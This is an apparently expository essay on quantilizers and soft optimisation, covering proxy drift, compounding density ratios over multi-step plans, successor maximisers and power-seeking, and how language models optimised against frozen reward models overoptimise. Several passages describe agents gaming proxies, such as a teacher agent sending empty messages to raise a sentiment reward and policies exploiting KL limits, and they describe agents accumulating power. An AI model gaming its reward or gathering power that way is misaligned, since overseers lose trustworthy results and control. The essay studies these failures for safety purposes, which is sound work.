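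The earlier formula for the guaranteed true utility, 1 − q/2 − k/q, gives a rough idea of how often to retrain. The harder an agent optimises (the smaller its q), the sooner a given amount of drift in people's values makes its φ obsolete. Suppose drift raises the proxy's average error k by 0.005 a year. An agent with q = 0.1 and an initial error of 0.005 starts with a guarantee of 0.9 and loses 0.05 a year, so after nine years it guarantees no more than imitating γ would. An agent with q = 0.01 and an initial error of 0.00005 starts at 0.99 but falls to the level of imitation in about one year.

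Retraining brings back some of the incentives that freezing removed. If φ counts profits over ten years and the designers replace the agent after one, the agent has a reason to influence its successor's φ. It can do this through its trading records, which will probably become training data. If the designers made φ count only what happens before the replacement date, the agent would gain nothing by shaping its successor, but it would also ignore any later damage. For example, it would have a reason to sell crash insurance in the final month, because φ would count the premiums but not the payouts for a crash after the replacement date.

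Even without any such incentive, the density ratios multiply if the designers model each new base distribution γ on the previous agent's behaviour instead of on human traders. After three rounds at q = 0.1, an action can be 1,000 times as likely as it was among humans, although each agent is only a 10 per cent quantilizer.

Each new version is also an opportunity to relax the limits. A commenter on Gillen's post observed that people would always be tempted to let the agent optimise a little more, since each step adds little damage until one adds a lot. Gillen agreed, but thought people might be slightly less tempted to interfere with q if it were derived from theory than if somebody had chosen it by hand.

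### Asking without becoming certain

Steiner's question about feedback calls for a design between freezing φ and updating it fully. In one simple candidate, the agent uses a mixture after every answer: 90 per cent of the normal Bayesian update and 10 per cent of the φ it started with. In the pension example, the two utility functions began at 50–50, so the weight on the function that treats a crash as a disaster never falls below 5 per cent. After 1,000 answers, the agent would crash the market only for an extra profit of more than 0.05D, where D is the loss from the disaster. With normal updating, it would do so for an extra profit of about D/11,000,000.

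Steiner also asked whether such designs create perverse incentives, and that depends on how they keep the uncertainty. Mixing in the original φ satisfies Armstrong's conservation condition on average, provided the agent predicts the answers using the unmixed probabilities. The agent can't expect a question to move φ in a particular direction. A cruder rule, which simply stops any probability from going below 5 per cent or above 95, breaks the condition. Suppose a function starts at 10 per cent and one question would settle whether it is right. The expected probability after asking is

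0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14.

Asking now raises that function's probability from 10 to 14 per cent on average, so the agent has a reason to ask or avoid asking that is unrelated to learning the truth.

The mixed design makes the agent more cautious, but it doesn't make it defer for longer. Once the Bayesian part has settled, further answers change nothing, and the remaining 5 per cent is a fixed term in the average. The design also protects only functions that were already in φ, so the pensions are no safer.

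Another option is to let the owner refuse proposals without the quantilizer learning from the refusals. The quantilizer draws an action and, if the owner refuses it, draws again from the same distribution. Neither φ nor the ranking changes. Suppose the owner refuses 20 per cent of all proposals, including 95 per cent of the disastrous ones. If each draw has a 1 in 100 chance of being disastrous, the chance that the action finally taken is disastrous is 0.01 × 0.05/0.8, or 1 in 1,600. Refusals make accepted actions more likely, but only by a factor of 1/0.8, so the highest density ratio for a 1 per cent quantilizer rises from 100 to at most 125.

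The 95 per cent figure is the doubtful part. If φ came from the same owner's labels, it will tend to overrate the same plans the owner does, so the owner will be worst at spotting the disasters the agent is most likely to propose.

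## Long plans, successor agents and power

The 1/q bound covers a single decision. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and one reason is that density ratios multiply. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of n steps, each action can be up to 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution γ, so a whole sequence can be up to (1/q)^n times as likely. With q = 0.1, a ten-step sequence can be up to 10^10 times as likely.

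Suppose human traders borrow money to enlarge a bet on one day in ten, regardless of what they did the day before. The chance that they borrow ten days in a row is one in ten billion. If borrowing has the highest proxy score every day, a 10 per cent quantilizer that chooses separately each day will always borrow. It ends up with far more debt than any human trader would, although none of its daily actions was unusual.

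The agent can avoid this by quantilizing whole plans. If it draws from the top 10 per cent of ten-day plans, it borrows ten days in a row with a probability of at most one in a billion. It could also keep the ratio at ten by choosing each day's action with q = 0.1^(1/10) ≈ 0.79, which rejects only the worst fifth of actions. Over 250 trading days, the daily q would have to be 0.99, so the agent would do little more than imitate.

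The table compares these options, assuming that each day's proxy score under γ follows an independent normal distribution with standard deviation 1.

| Method | Highest density ratio over ten days | Average gain in total proxy score over γ |
|---|---|---|
| Each day at q = 0.1 | 10 billion | 17.5 |
| Each day at q = 0.79 | 10 | 3.6 |
| Whole plans at q = 0.1 | 10 | 5.5 |

For the same density ratio, an agent gains more by sampling whole plans than by selecting leniently at each step, but good whole plans are hard to find. If a job needs ten steps to go right and humans get each one right a tenth of the time, an agent has to draw about ten billion whole plans to find one that works. If it can check each step as it goes, it needs about 100 draws. A plan must also include how to react to events, so the agent has to sample policies rather than fixed sequences of actions. Gillen considers sampling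 whole sequences of actions impractical for both reasons.

Carey quantilized whole runs in his experiments. He took recordings of people doing a task, kept the runs with the highest proxy scores and trained a network to imitate them. On all three tasks, agents trained to maximise the proxy did badly by the true score, and the quantilizers beat them. On Hopper, a simulated hopping robot with forward lean as its proxy, the 1 per cent quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only task for which the theory gives quantilizers a guarantee. Carey notes that the guarantee may fail in practice because the agent has only samples from γ and approximates the quantilizer. The pinball data consisted of 380 games, so the top 1 per cent was fewer than four games.

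### When harms add up separately

Taylor's paper includes a case in which quantilizing step by step is safe. The steps are games that don't affect one another, and their hidden costs add up. If each day is one game with an average cost of c under γ, the agent's expected cost over ten days is at most 10c/q, which is still only 1/q times the human total of 10c.

This *cost-independence* assumption may hold for an agent that writes reports for ten unrelated clients, but it fails in the borrowing example, where the tenth loan is dangerous because of the other nine. It can also fail even when the costs do add up, if the agent's earlier actions lead to situations in which ordinary human behaviour does more harm than usual.

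### Drawing a plan one step at a time

Gillen proposes avoiding the assumption by factorising the distribution over plans. The agent first works out which distribution over whole plans it should follow, then draws the first action from that distribution and each later action conditional on the earlier ones.

For example, an agent makes two trades, and under γ each is equally likely to be any size from 1 to 10. The proxy score is the sum of the two sizes. Of the 100 possible pairs, the top ten are those with a sum of at least 17. An agent that quantilizes over pairs at q = 0.1 chooses each of these with a probability of one in ten, which is ten times its probability under γ. Four of the ten pairs start with a 10, three with a 9, two with an 8 and one with a 7, so the agent draws its first trade with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. After a 10, the second trade can be anything from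 7 to 10, but after a 7 it has to be a 10. An agent that quantilized each trade separately at q = 0.1 would always choose 10 and 10, making that pair 100 times as likely as it is under γ.

The agent can also sample the parts of a plan in whatever order is easiest. Gillen suggests that a sophisticated planner might start from the goal, work out what must be true halfway through the plan, and quantilize towards that intermediate state.

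However, the agent has to know how many good plans start with a trade of 10 to give that first trade its 40 per cent, which is easy with 100 pairs but hard with ten billion ten-step plans. Charlie Steiner objected that a true factorisation would solve the problem of individually likely actions forming an unlikely plan, but that exact factorisations of the space of policies are rare. In principle, the rules of probability let an agent split any distribution into steps, so his objection is best read as one about splits that an agent can compute. Approximate splits bring the compounding back. If each of ten steps overstates a probability by a factor of 1.2, the plan's ratio can be 1.2^10 ≈ 6.2 times too high.

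Gillen replied that γ should be easy to factorise approximately in many ways. He hoped to prove that some approximations leave q unchanged or nearly unchanged, but he hadn't yet worked on it. In case the factorisation has to be nearly exact, he suggested correcting an approximate one by *rejection sampling*, in which the agent draws plans from a convenient distribution and discards some so that the rest have the right probabilities. The agent can do this because it knows the right probability of any plan it has drawn, which is γ/q for a plan in the top slice and zero for any other.

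In the two-trade example, a convenient sampler might draw both trades at random from 7 to 10. Ten of the 16 possible pairs add up to at least 17, so the agent keeps 62.5 per cent of its draws, compared with 10 per cent if it sampled from γ. But the sampler has to cover the whole top slice. If it never drew a 7 first, the remaining nine pairs would each get a probability of 1/9, and the density ratio would rise from 10 to 11.1. The agent also needs to know the slice's cutoff score, which is hard to estimate when q is tiny. Rejection sampling is therefore a reasonable way to handle moderate errors in the factorisation, but very rare plans remain hard to find.

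### Limiting time spent in each state

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, took a different approach in 2018, which limits how much time the agent spends in each situation. She considers a finite *Markov decision process*, which has finitely many states and actions, and in which the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current state and action. Each state s has a proxy reward R(s) and a hidden penalty that is never negative. Write Z(s) for the share of time the agent spends in s, counting later steps for less, and Z₀(s) for the same share under a base policy. If the average penalty under the base policy is at most η, the agent's worst-case value is

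Σ Z(s)R(s) − η · max Z(s)/Z₀(s).

This has the same form as the worst-case score of a single-decision quantilizer, and the ratio doesn't multiply from step to step.

Suppose human traders spend 50 per cent of their time in cash (reward 0), 49 per cent in shares (reward 1) and 1 per cent deep in debt (reward 3), and the agent can divide its time as it likes. With η = 0.1, it does best to spend 98 per cent of its time in shares and 2 per cent in debt. The highest ratio is then 2, and the guarantee is 1.04 − 0.2 = 0.84, compared with 0.42 for imitation. The agent would stay in debt permanently only if η were below 0.02.

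Kosoy proves that the best policy needs to depend only on the current state and the time, or on the state alone if later steps are discounted geometrically. She also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy, so quantilizing in this setting isn't qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation.

The main limitation is that harm must be a property of single states. If ten loans in a row are harmful only as a series, the state has to record the last ten days, and the number of states grows exponentially with the length of that record. The agent must also know the process in advance and avoid every state that the base policy never reaches, however good it is.

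### Building a maximiser

Limiting the agent's own plans may not be enough if one of them creates another agent. An agent is *reflectively stable* if it has no reason to replace its way of making decisions, either by rewriting itself or by building a successor that decides differently. Arbital's *Mild optimization* distinguishes this from reflective consistency. A satisficer is reflectively consistent because it would accept building another satisficer, but it isn't reflectively stable, since it may equally accept building a maximiser. It could also start maximising without building a new agent, because at many points in a computation, picking the top-ranked solution is as easy as picking a random good one.

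For a quantilizer, the risk depends on how often actions drawn from γ build maximisers. In the earlier example, a 1 per cent quantilizer had at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per decision of launching an unrestricted profit-maximising program. At that maximum rate, it has a 63 per cent chance of launching at least one over 10,000 decisions, and a single launch may be enough to cause serious harm if nobody can stop the program.

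Humans may also build maximisers much more often than that example assumed. Traders routinely run software that searches for the most profitable portfolio. If they run it in one decision out of 100, the bound allows a 1 per cent quantilizer to run such software every time. The quantilizer's software may be much stronger than a human's, but a γ that records only "run an optimiser" gives both the same probability.

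Gillen accepts that quantilizers aren't always reflectively stable. His best guess at a remedy is to penalise policies that gain much more power than the quantilizer should have, using a method called *attainable utility preservation*. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes the method as rewarding an agent for its task while penalising it for changing its ability to do various other tasks. An agent that takes over the exchange can do far more than before, so it receives a large penalty. The method produced cautious but effective behaviour in small grid worlds, even when the other tasks were random, and also worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life.

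Turner doesn't claim to have a method that reliably prevents AI systems from seeking power. Successor agents are especially difficult for the penalty to handle, because if it measures only what the agent itself can do, it might not count a maximiser running on somebody else's computer. Gillen regards impact penalties as treating a symptom of Goodhart's law, whereas soft optimisation is meant to address the cause. He needs such a penalty here, which suggests that soft optimisation doesn't address the whole problem.

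### Can a quantilizer be stable?

A commenter on Gillen's post wrote that quantilizing agents can in fact be reflectively stable, and that work by Alex Appel showing this would soon be public. That work, *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, argues that an agent with worst-case preferences (the infrafunctions described earlier) keeps randomising however smart it gets, and concludes that stable quantilizers are an option again.

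This answers the objection that a quantilizer would want to turn itself into a maximiser, but not whether it might build a harmful one by chance. A commenter on the post argued that the assumed bound ε on the proxy's average error under γ hides most of the difficulty. With such a bound, an ordinary quantilizer that chooses its policy once is already stable. If building a maximiser would lead to low true utility despite a high proxy score, then building one must be rare under γ, or the bound would be false.

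For example, suppose building a maximiser has a proxy score of 1 and a true utility of 0. If ε is 0.0001, γ can build a maximiser at most once in 10,000 times, and a 1 per cent quantilizer can build one at most once in 100 times. The reply that the safety comes from ε seems right. But the infrafunction result still matters, because it gives an agent that can rewrite itself a reason to keep quantilizing.

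### Power under most utility functions

A quantilizer might also gather power without building anything. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that many ways of making decisions favour keeping options open, which is roughly what they mean by seeking power. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, the player can go left and die, or go right and get a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. In four of them a fruit is the best outcome, so a maximiser stays alive. A fruit is also the worst outcome in four of the six, so an agent that minimises utility stays alive just as often.

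Suppose one set of options contains n copies of another. Then for any utility function, at least n times as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for maximisers, satisficers, agents that pick the best of several random options, and quantilizers. For quantilizers, they assume that γ is uniform over the available options.

That assumption matters a great deal. With a uniform γ, Pac-Man survives two-thirds of the time even at q = 1, when the agent ignores utility completely, so the tendency to survive is already in the base distribution. If γ instead gives dying a probability of 98 per cent and each fruit 1 per cent, a 50 per cent quantilizer survives at most 4 per cent of the time under all six assignments. Turner and Tadepalli also have a more general theorem for rules that depend only on the options' expected utilities.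 It doesn't cover a quantilizer with a non-uniform γ, whose choices also depend on each option's probability under γ.

One critic called quantilizing a dead end, arguing that even for an agent with a modest goal, such as making a few trillion paperclips, the surest plan may be to stop people from interfering. That is a serious problem if such plans are common under γ. If they are rare enough, the 1/q bound keeps them rare for the quantilizer too, even if every utility function favours them.

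Milder forms of power-seeking are much more common among humans. Traders build up reserves, seek promotion and make themselves hard to replace. If one in ten does so at any opportunity, a 10 per cent quantilizer may do so every time. Over a long series of separate decisions, it could accumulate far more power than any human trader through steps that are each normal.

### The temptation to lower q

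A quantilizer's operators have a standing reason to loosen its limit by lowering q, because that makes it more useful. Suppose one human plan in 10,000 solves a hard problem by the proxy's standard, and one in a million is a disaster that also counts as a solution. The operators try 100 plans at each value of q.

| q | Chance that a plan counts as a solution | Chance that a plan is a disaster | Chance of any disaster in 100 plans |
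|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 0.1% | about 10% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 1% | 63% |

Each tenfold reduction in q gives ten times as many solutions. The operators have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through the first three settings without a disaster, so their experience will probably encourage them to try the fourth.

They can also loosen the limit without changing q. If they ask a 10 per cent quantilizer for 20 plans and use the best one, the density ratio can reach 200. Splitting a job into more steps and quantilizing each one has a similar effect.

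Gillen concedes that the limit in his scheme will be tempting to bypass, but the scheme permits harder optimisation if φ is improved first. He expects the damage from Goodhart's law to stay constant as φ and the strength of optimisation improve together. In the earlier example with evenly spread scores, the worst-case loss even shrinks, from 0.05 to 0.005, as the average error falls from 0.005 to 0.00005.

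But changing q is immediate, while improving φ takes time. Turner describes a researcher whose laboratory has just made a breakthrough that its own safety experts don't consider safe to deploy. The experts' worries will seem hypothetical to the researcher compared with the certain personal gain from deploying it, and another laboratory may go ahead even if this one holds back.

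## Language models optimised against a frozen reward model

Developers of language models already have to choose how hard to optimise a fixed proxy. They start from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text and can produce many different answers to a prompt. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people prefer, then freeze it. Some developers train the language model to score well on the reward model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Others leave the language model unchanged and use the scores to choose among its answers.

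The pretrained model serves as the base distribution γ, and the frozen reward model corresponds to a distribution φ that puts all its probability on one utility function. The optimisation is soft if something keeps the answers close to what the pretrained model would have produced. Nothing corrects the reward model during a single round of optimisation, though developers may later collect new comparisons and train a new one.

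### Three ways to stay near the base model

*Best-of-n sampling* draws n answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. An answer with probability p under the base model appears among the n draws with probability at most np, so it is returned with probability at most np. The density ratio is therefore at most n, and the quantilizer's bound on hidden harm holds with n in place of 1/q.

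*KL-penalised* reinforcement learning maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy for this objective. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the base model) × exp(reward/β),

so a smaller β means harder optimisation. Actual training only approximates this policy.

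If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the base model, the three methods are fairly similar. The table compares them at an average score of 0.95, with KL divergence in nats (units based on natural logarithms).

| Method | Setting | Highest density ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizing | q = 0.1 | 10 | 2.303 |
| Best-of-n | n = 19 | 19 | 1.997 |
| KL penalty | β = 0.05 | 20 | 1.996 |

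For this score, the quantilizer has the lowest density ratio and the KL penalty has the lowest KL divergence, though best-of-n's is almost as low. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gets even closer to the lowest KL divergence by drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution and adding one. When scores are uniformly distributed, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum. Its density ratio is at most the average number of samples.

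The methods differ much more when a few answers score far above the rest. Quantilizing and best-of-n use only the ranking, so the size of the gap doesn't affect them, but it does affect the KL penalty, which uses the scores themselves. Suppose one answer in a million scores 1 and all the others score 0. Best-of-19 returns the outlier at most 19 times in a million. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 multiplies the outlier's weight by e^10, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to 2.2 per cent. With β = 0.05, the factor is e^20, or about 485 million, and the probability rises to 99.8 per cent.

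When rewards range from 0 to R, the density ratio under a KL penalty can be as high as exp(R/β). This is an upper bound because normalising the weights can only reduce them, although Huang and colleagues print it as a lower bound.

### Why a KL limit protects less

KL divergence is an average, so a rare event adds little to it even if its probability has grown enormously. Suppose an agent raises the probability of some event from one in a million to one in a hundred and otherwise behaves like the base model. The KL divergence is

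0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

The event is now 10,000 times as likely. A quantilizer's KL divergence is ln(1/q), so one with the same divergence of 0.082 nats has a q of about 0.92. It can multiply the probability of any event by at most 1/q, or about 1.09.

The difference remains at larger budgets. A KL divergence of ten nats is enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 76 per cent, while a quantilizer with the same KL divergence can raise it to at most 2.2 per cent.

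A limit on *total variation distance*, which measures how much probability an agent has moved from some actions to others, is even weaker than a limit on KL divergence. A limit of 0.01 lets the agent take the action that scores highest on the proxy an extra 1 per cent of the time, even if the base model would never take it. A finite KL divergence would rule that action out. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that under a total variation limit, only the actions that maximise the proxy become more likely.

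Kwa and colleagues show how an agent can exploit the weakness of a KL limit when the proxy has a heavy tail. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x². An agent that raises the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred adds about 20 to its average score, with the KL divergence of 0.082 nats just calculated. It can add the same 20 with a KL divergence of only 0.0013 nats by raising the probability of scores above 100,000 from one in ten billion to one in 10,000. By targeting still higher scores, the agent can reach any average score with a KL divergence as close to zero as it likes. If the extreme scores come from errors in the proxy, true utility stays the same.

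They then checked whether real reward models have such tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens (word fragments) with two reward models, and 16,000 outputs of a Llama chat model with one of them. The scores on the Llama outputs looked roughly normal. They also searched for text with a very high score. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

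This is reassuring about two reward models, and a developer can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward. But light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues also expect that real errors are related to true utility, which can make selection go wrong even without heavy tails. A trading agent rewarded with dollar profit would be a worse case than a chatbot, since market returns are known for extreme values.

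### When the base model is a learned imitation

All of these limits are relative to the base model, which is a prediction of how people behave. Training a model to imitate people makes it give reasonable probability to what they do, but doesn't ensure that it gives almost no probability to what they would never do, particularly in situations its training data don't cover.

Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about an ideal imitator that predicts its demonstrators by Solomonoff induction, which favours hypotheses with short programs. Suppose it has learned from human traders. For each hypothesis about how the traders behave, there is a second under which they behave identically until something new happens, such as an exchange opening on the Moon, and then do whatever maximises the proxy. If the second hypothesis needs a program 20 bits longer, its prior probability is about a millionth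 of the first's. No past data can separate the two, because they make the same predictions about everything so far.

When the new exchange opens, an agent with a KL limit can therefore start maximising the proxy. The switch uses about ln(2^20) ≈ 13.9 nats of the limit, and each further step uses very little, because the imitator assigns high probability to the agent continuing to behave as it just has. More training data hardly helps. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

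The 20 bits are only an illustration. A program that searches for the best policy could be much longer, and the agent would then need a larger KL budget. A limit on the density ratio does better here, but it also compares the agent with the imitator rather than with the traders. If the imitator gives the maximising behaviour a probability of one in a million, a 1 per cent quantilizer over whole policies adopts it with a probability of at most one in 10,000, even though the traders themselves might never have done it.

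Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument by training an agent built on Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher in a written conversation. The same base model wrote the student's lines. The agent's reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were, and its KL budget for the whole conversation was fixed at either 10 or 20 nats.

The agents, which played the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student tends to answer an empty message with an empty reply, which the classifier gives a neutral score of 0.5. The 20-nat agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. Later ones used little more of it because the base model, given the earlier ones, assigned them high probability. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies and so increased the reward. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared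 transcripts, it preferred the untrained base model to the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time.

A KL budget of 10 nats allows an agent to always do something that the base model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep saying nothing to a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent's behaviour diverged more from that of real people than from the base model's imitation of them. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent was silent at least as often, although the budget per token was smaller. Developers who track KL divergence per token could miss this.

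The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect an imitator into simple, inhuman behaviour with only a small KL penalty. The theorem also requires that maximising a proxy be simple enough to keep the penalty small, which the experiment doesn't show, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

The proposed remedy is a *pessimistic* imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. If three models give an action probabilities of 2 per cent, 1 per cent and zero, the imitator gives it zero, and no agent with a finite KL budget can take it. The imitator's probabilities then add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true demonstrator is among the models, an agent that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to the demonstrator. The remedy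 is untested because nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator. An agent that often meets new situations might also ask for help very often.

### How true quality changes with optimisation

Most experiments on overoptimisation replace people with a second, stronger reward model, called the *gold* model, because collecting human judgements at every level of optimisation would cost too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* established this method. A gold model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters were trained on most of those labels. As optimisation against a proxy increased, the gold score rose and then fell.

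For best-of-n, the gold score fitted the curve

d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The researchers chose this form using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence. So if the best n were 19, all the benefit would have gone by about n = 8,000.

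Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons both improved the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty acted like early stopping, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain in proxy score, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

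Khalaf and colleagues try to find the amount of optimisation at which average true reward peaks. They claim to prove that for best-of-n and similar methods, average true reward either moves in one direction as optimisation increases or turns exactly once. A developer who finds a turning point would then know it is the only one. But the theorem can't be right for every true reward. Suppose true reward is 1 for answers between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of proxy score and for the top one in 100,000, and 0 for all others. As n increases, average true reward rises, falls and then rises again, so it turns twice.

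| n | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.95 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 |

Here the average rises, falls and rises again. The claim does hold if true reward rises to a single peak and then falls as the proxy percentile increases, as it did in the experiments where overoptimisation occurred. Even then, overoptimisation isn't inevitable, despite the theorem's name, because true reward may keep rising.

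Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and calculates the setting at which true reward stops improving. Like Gillen's scheme, it measures the proxy's reliability once and uses the result to set the strength of optimisation. It can also tune *soft best-of-n*, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). At λ = 0 this is the same as sampling from the base model, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. For any λ, its density ratio relative to the base model never exceeds n.

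In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy misleading for only the top 5 per cent of 60,000 answers to a single prompt. From about n = 50, tuned soft best-of-n had an expected true reward about 10 per cent higher than best-of-n. In a more realistic test, they trained small proxies on comparisons labelled by a gold model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. When overoptimisation occurred, tuning avoided the decline in true reward. Where the proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

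### Pessimistic sampling

In best-of-n, the same number controls both the search for good answers and the selection for errors. The pessimistic sampler that Huang and colleagues propose separates the two:

1. It draws N answers from the base model and scores them.
2. It gives each answer a weight of (score − cutoff)/β, or zero if the score is below the cutoff, and sets the cutoff so that the weights average one.
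3. It draws again from the base model and accepts each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. If it accepts none of N answers, it returns one more ordinary draw.

This approximates the best policy under the χ² penalty described earlier, and β controls how strongly it selects. Increasing N improves only the approximation. Because the weights grow in proportion to the score instead of exponentially, the density ratio is at most about R/β + 1. In the example with one outlier in a million, a β of 0.05 gives the outlier a probability of 21 in a million, compared with 99.8 per cent under a KL penalty with the same β. The sampler needs on the order of R/β draws, whereas sampling from the KL-penalised policy by the same method can take exp(R/β).

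Huang and colleagues tested the sampler on questions with known answers, so they could measure correctness instead of a gold score. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in per cent, over the base model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Reward model | Pessimistic sampler | Best of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | +0.9 | −5.6 |
| GEMMA-RM, 2 billion | +5.6 | +4.1 |
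| LLAMA-RM, 3 billion | +12.0 | +12.1 |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +12.4 | +13.1 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n did worse than not optimising, and pessimism prevented this. With the two strongest, pessimism made no clear difference. Over three sets of questions and four reward models, the pessimistic sampler had the higher average in eight of twelve comparisons, but many of the differences weren't statistically significant. The comparisons also somewhat favour the pessimistic sampler, because they used its best β but kept n fixed at 8,192.

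Huang and colleagues suspect that the task explains the small gap. Their theory predicts that best-of-n with a good choice of n is close to optimal when every answer is either right or wrong. They expect a larger advantage where quality is a matter of degree, such as in grading whole proofs.

A developer could also express uncertainty by training several reward models and using the lowest of their scores, which is a worst case over a small set of utility functions. Khalaf and colleagues report that earlier work tried such ensembles, among other defences, with varying success. Using the lowest score does not protect against an error that all the models share.

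### Average quality and rare disasters

Comparing a proxy with a gold model shows how the proxy's errors relative to that model grow under optimisation, but the gold model is not true utility, and the comparison misses errors that both models share. Human evaluators are an imperfect standard too. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes work by Wen and others in which models trained with human feedback became better at persuading evaluators to accept incorrect answers. In that case, both the proxy and human scores may rise while true quality falls.

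Average scores also give very little information about disasters. Suppose an optimised model gives a catastrophic answer once in 100,000 times. A test of one answer to each of 800 prompts would include no catastrophic answers 99 per cent of the time. If an ordinary failure lowers utility by 1 and a catastrophic answer is as bad as 1,000 ordinary failures, catastrophic answers lower average true utility by 0.01. A gold model whose lowest score corresponds to an ordinary failure would register a loss of only 0.00001.

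More samples would help only if the evaluation could identify a disaster. Khalaf and colleagues scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, about ten million in all, enough to include some one-in-a-million answers. But a gold model trained on ordinary preferences might give a dangerous answer a good score if it reads well. In the maths tests, the worst possible outcome is a wrong answer. These experiments are good evidence that moderate selection can beat both no selection and extreme selection on average. For rare harms, the case for soft optimisation still depends on the density-ratio bound and on how rare those harms are under the base model.

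### How to train a quantilizer

The simplest quantilizer for a language model is the sampling procedure described earlier, which draws m answers and returns one of the best k at random. It needs no training. An answer that the model gives with probability p appears mp times on average among the m samples, and each copy is returned with probability at most 1/k, so the procedure returns that answer with probability at most (m/k)p. The 1/q bound therefore holds exactly with q = k/m, even when m is small.

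Best-of-n is the k = 1 case of picking at random from the best k of n samples. Best-of-10 and a random pick from the best ten of 100 have the same limit on the density ratio. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average score is about 0.91 for best-of-10 and about 0.95 for the random pick, which needs ten times as many samples.

A satisficing version, which keeps drawing until an answer clears a threshold, has no fixed bound on its density ratio unless the developers limit the number of draws. If it declines to answer after N draws fail to clear the threshold, the ratio is at most N.

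These limits apply to a single answer. In a conversation of 20 turns with best-of-4 at each turn, an exchange can become up to 4^20, or about a trillion, times as likely as it would be without selection.

Sampling many answers every time takes a lot of compute, so developers may prefer to train a network to imitate the selected answers. Carey similarly trained networks to imitate human runs in his simulated games. For Hopper, he and a volunteer recorded 3,835 runs in about four hours, and small networks learned to predict the players' movements.

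The 1/q bound may not hold for agents trained this way. It didn't apply to Carey's Hopper agents because they used the average of the predicted movements at each joint instead of drawing one at random. In Video Pinball, the agents' proxy scores showed no clear trend as q became smaller, so imitating a better slice of the games did not reliably produce higher scores.

A network that imitates a quantilizer very well can still break the bound. If it behaves like a perfect quantilizer 99 per cent of the time and arbitrarily the other 1 per cent, its training loss is at most 0.01 nats worse than perfect, which developers would hardly notice. Yet an answer that the base model gives once in a million times could make up 1 per cent of the network's answers.

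Developers can repair this in language models because they can calculate the exact probability of a complete answer under both the trained network and the base model. They can discard any answer whose density ratio exceeds 1/q and draw again, without judging whether the answer is harmful. If a share A of the answers passes this check, the final ratio is at most 1/(qA). For a 10 per cent quantilizer with 90 per cent of answers passing, the limit would be about 11.

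Developers separately decide whether to train the selection into the network or apply it to a base model's answers. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, uses an economic model to argue that training a language model towards one fixed objective makes it less useful when objectives are uncertain and can amplify errors in the reward. Selecting among a base model's answers keeps the language model separate from the reward model, so developers can replace a faulty reward model without retraining anything else. They can also lower q very easily.

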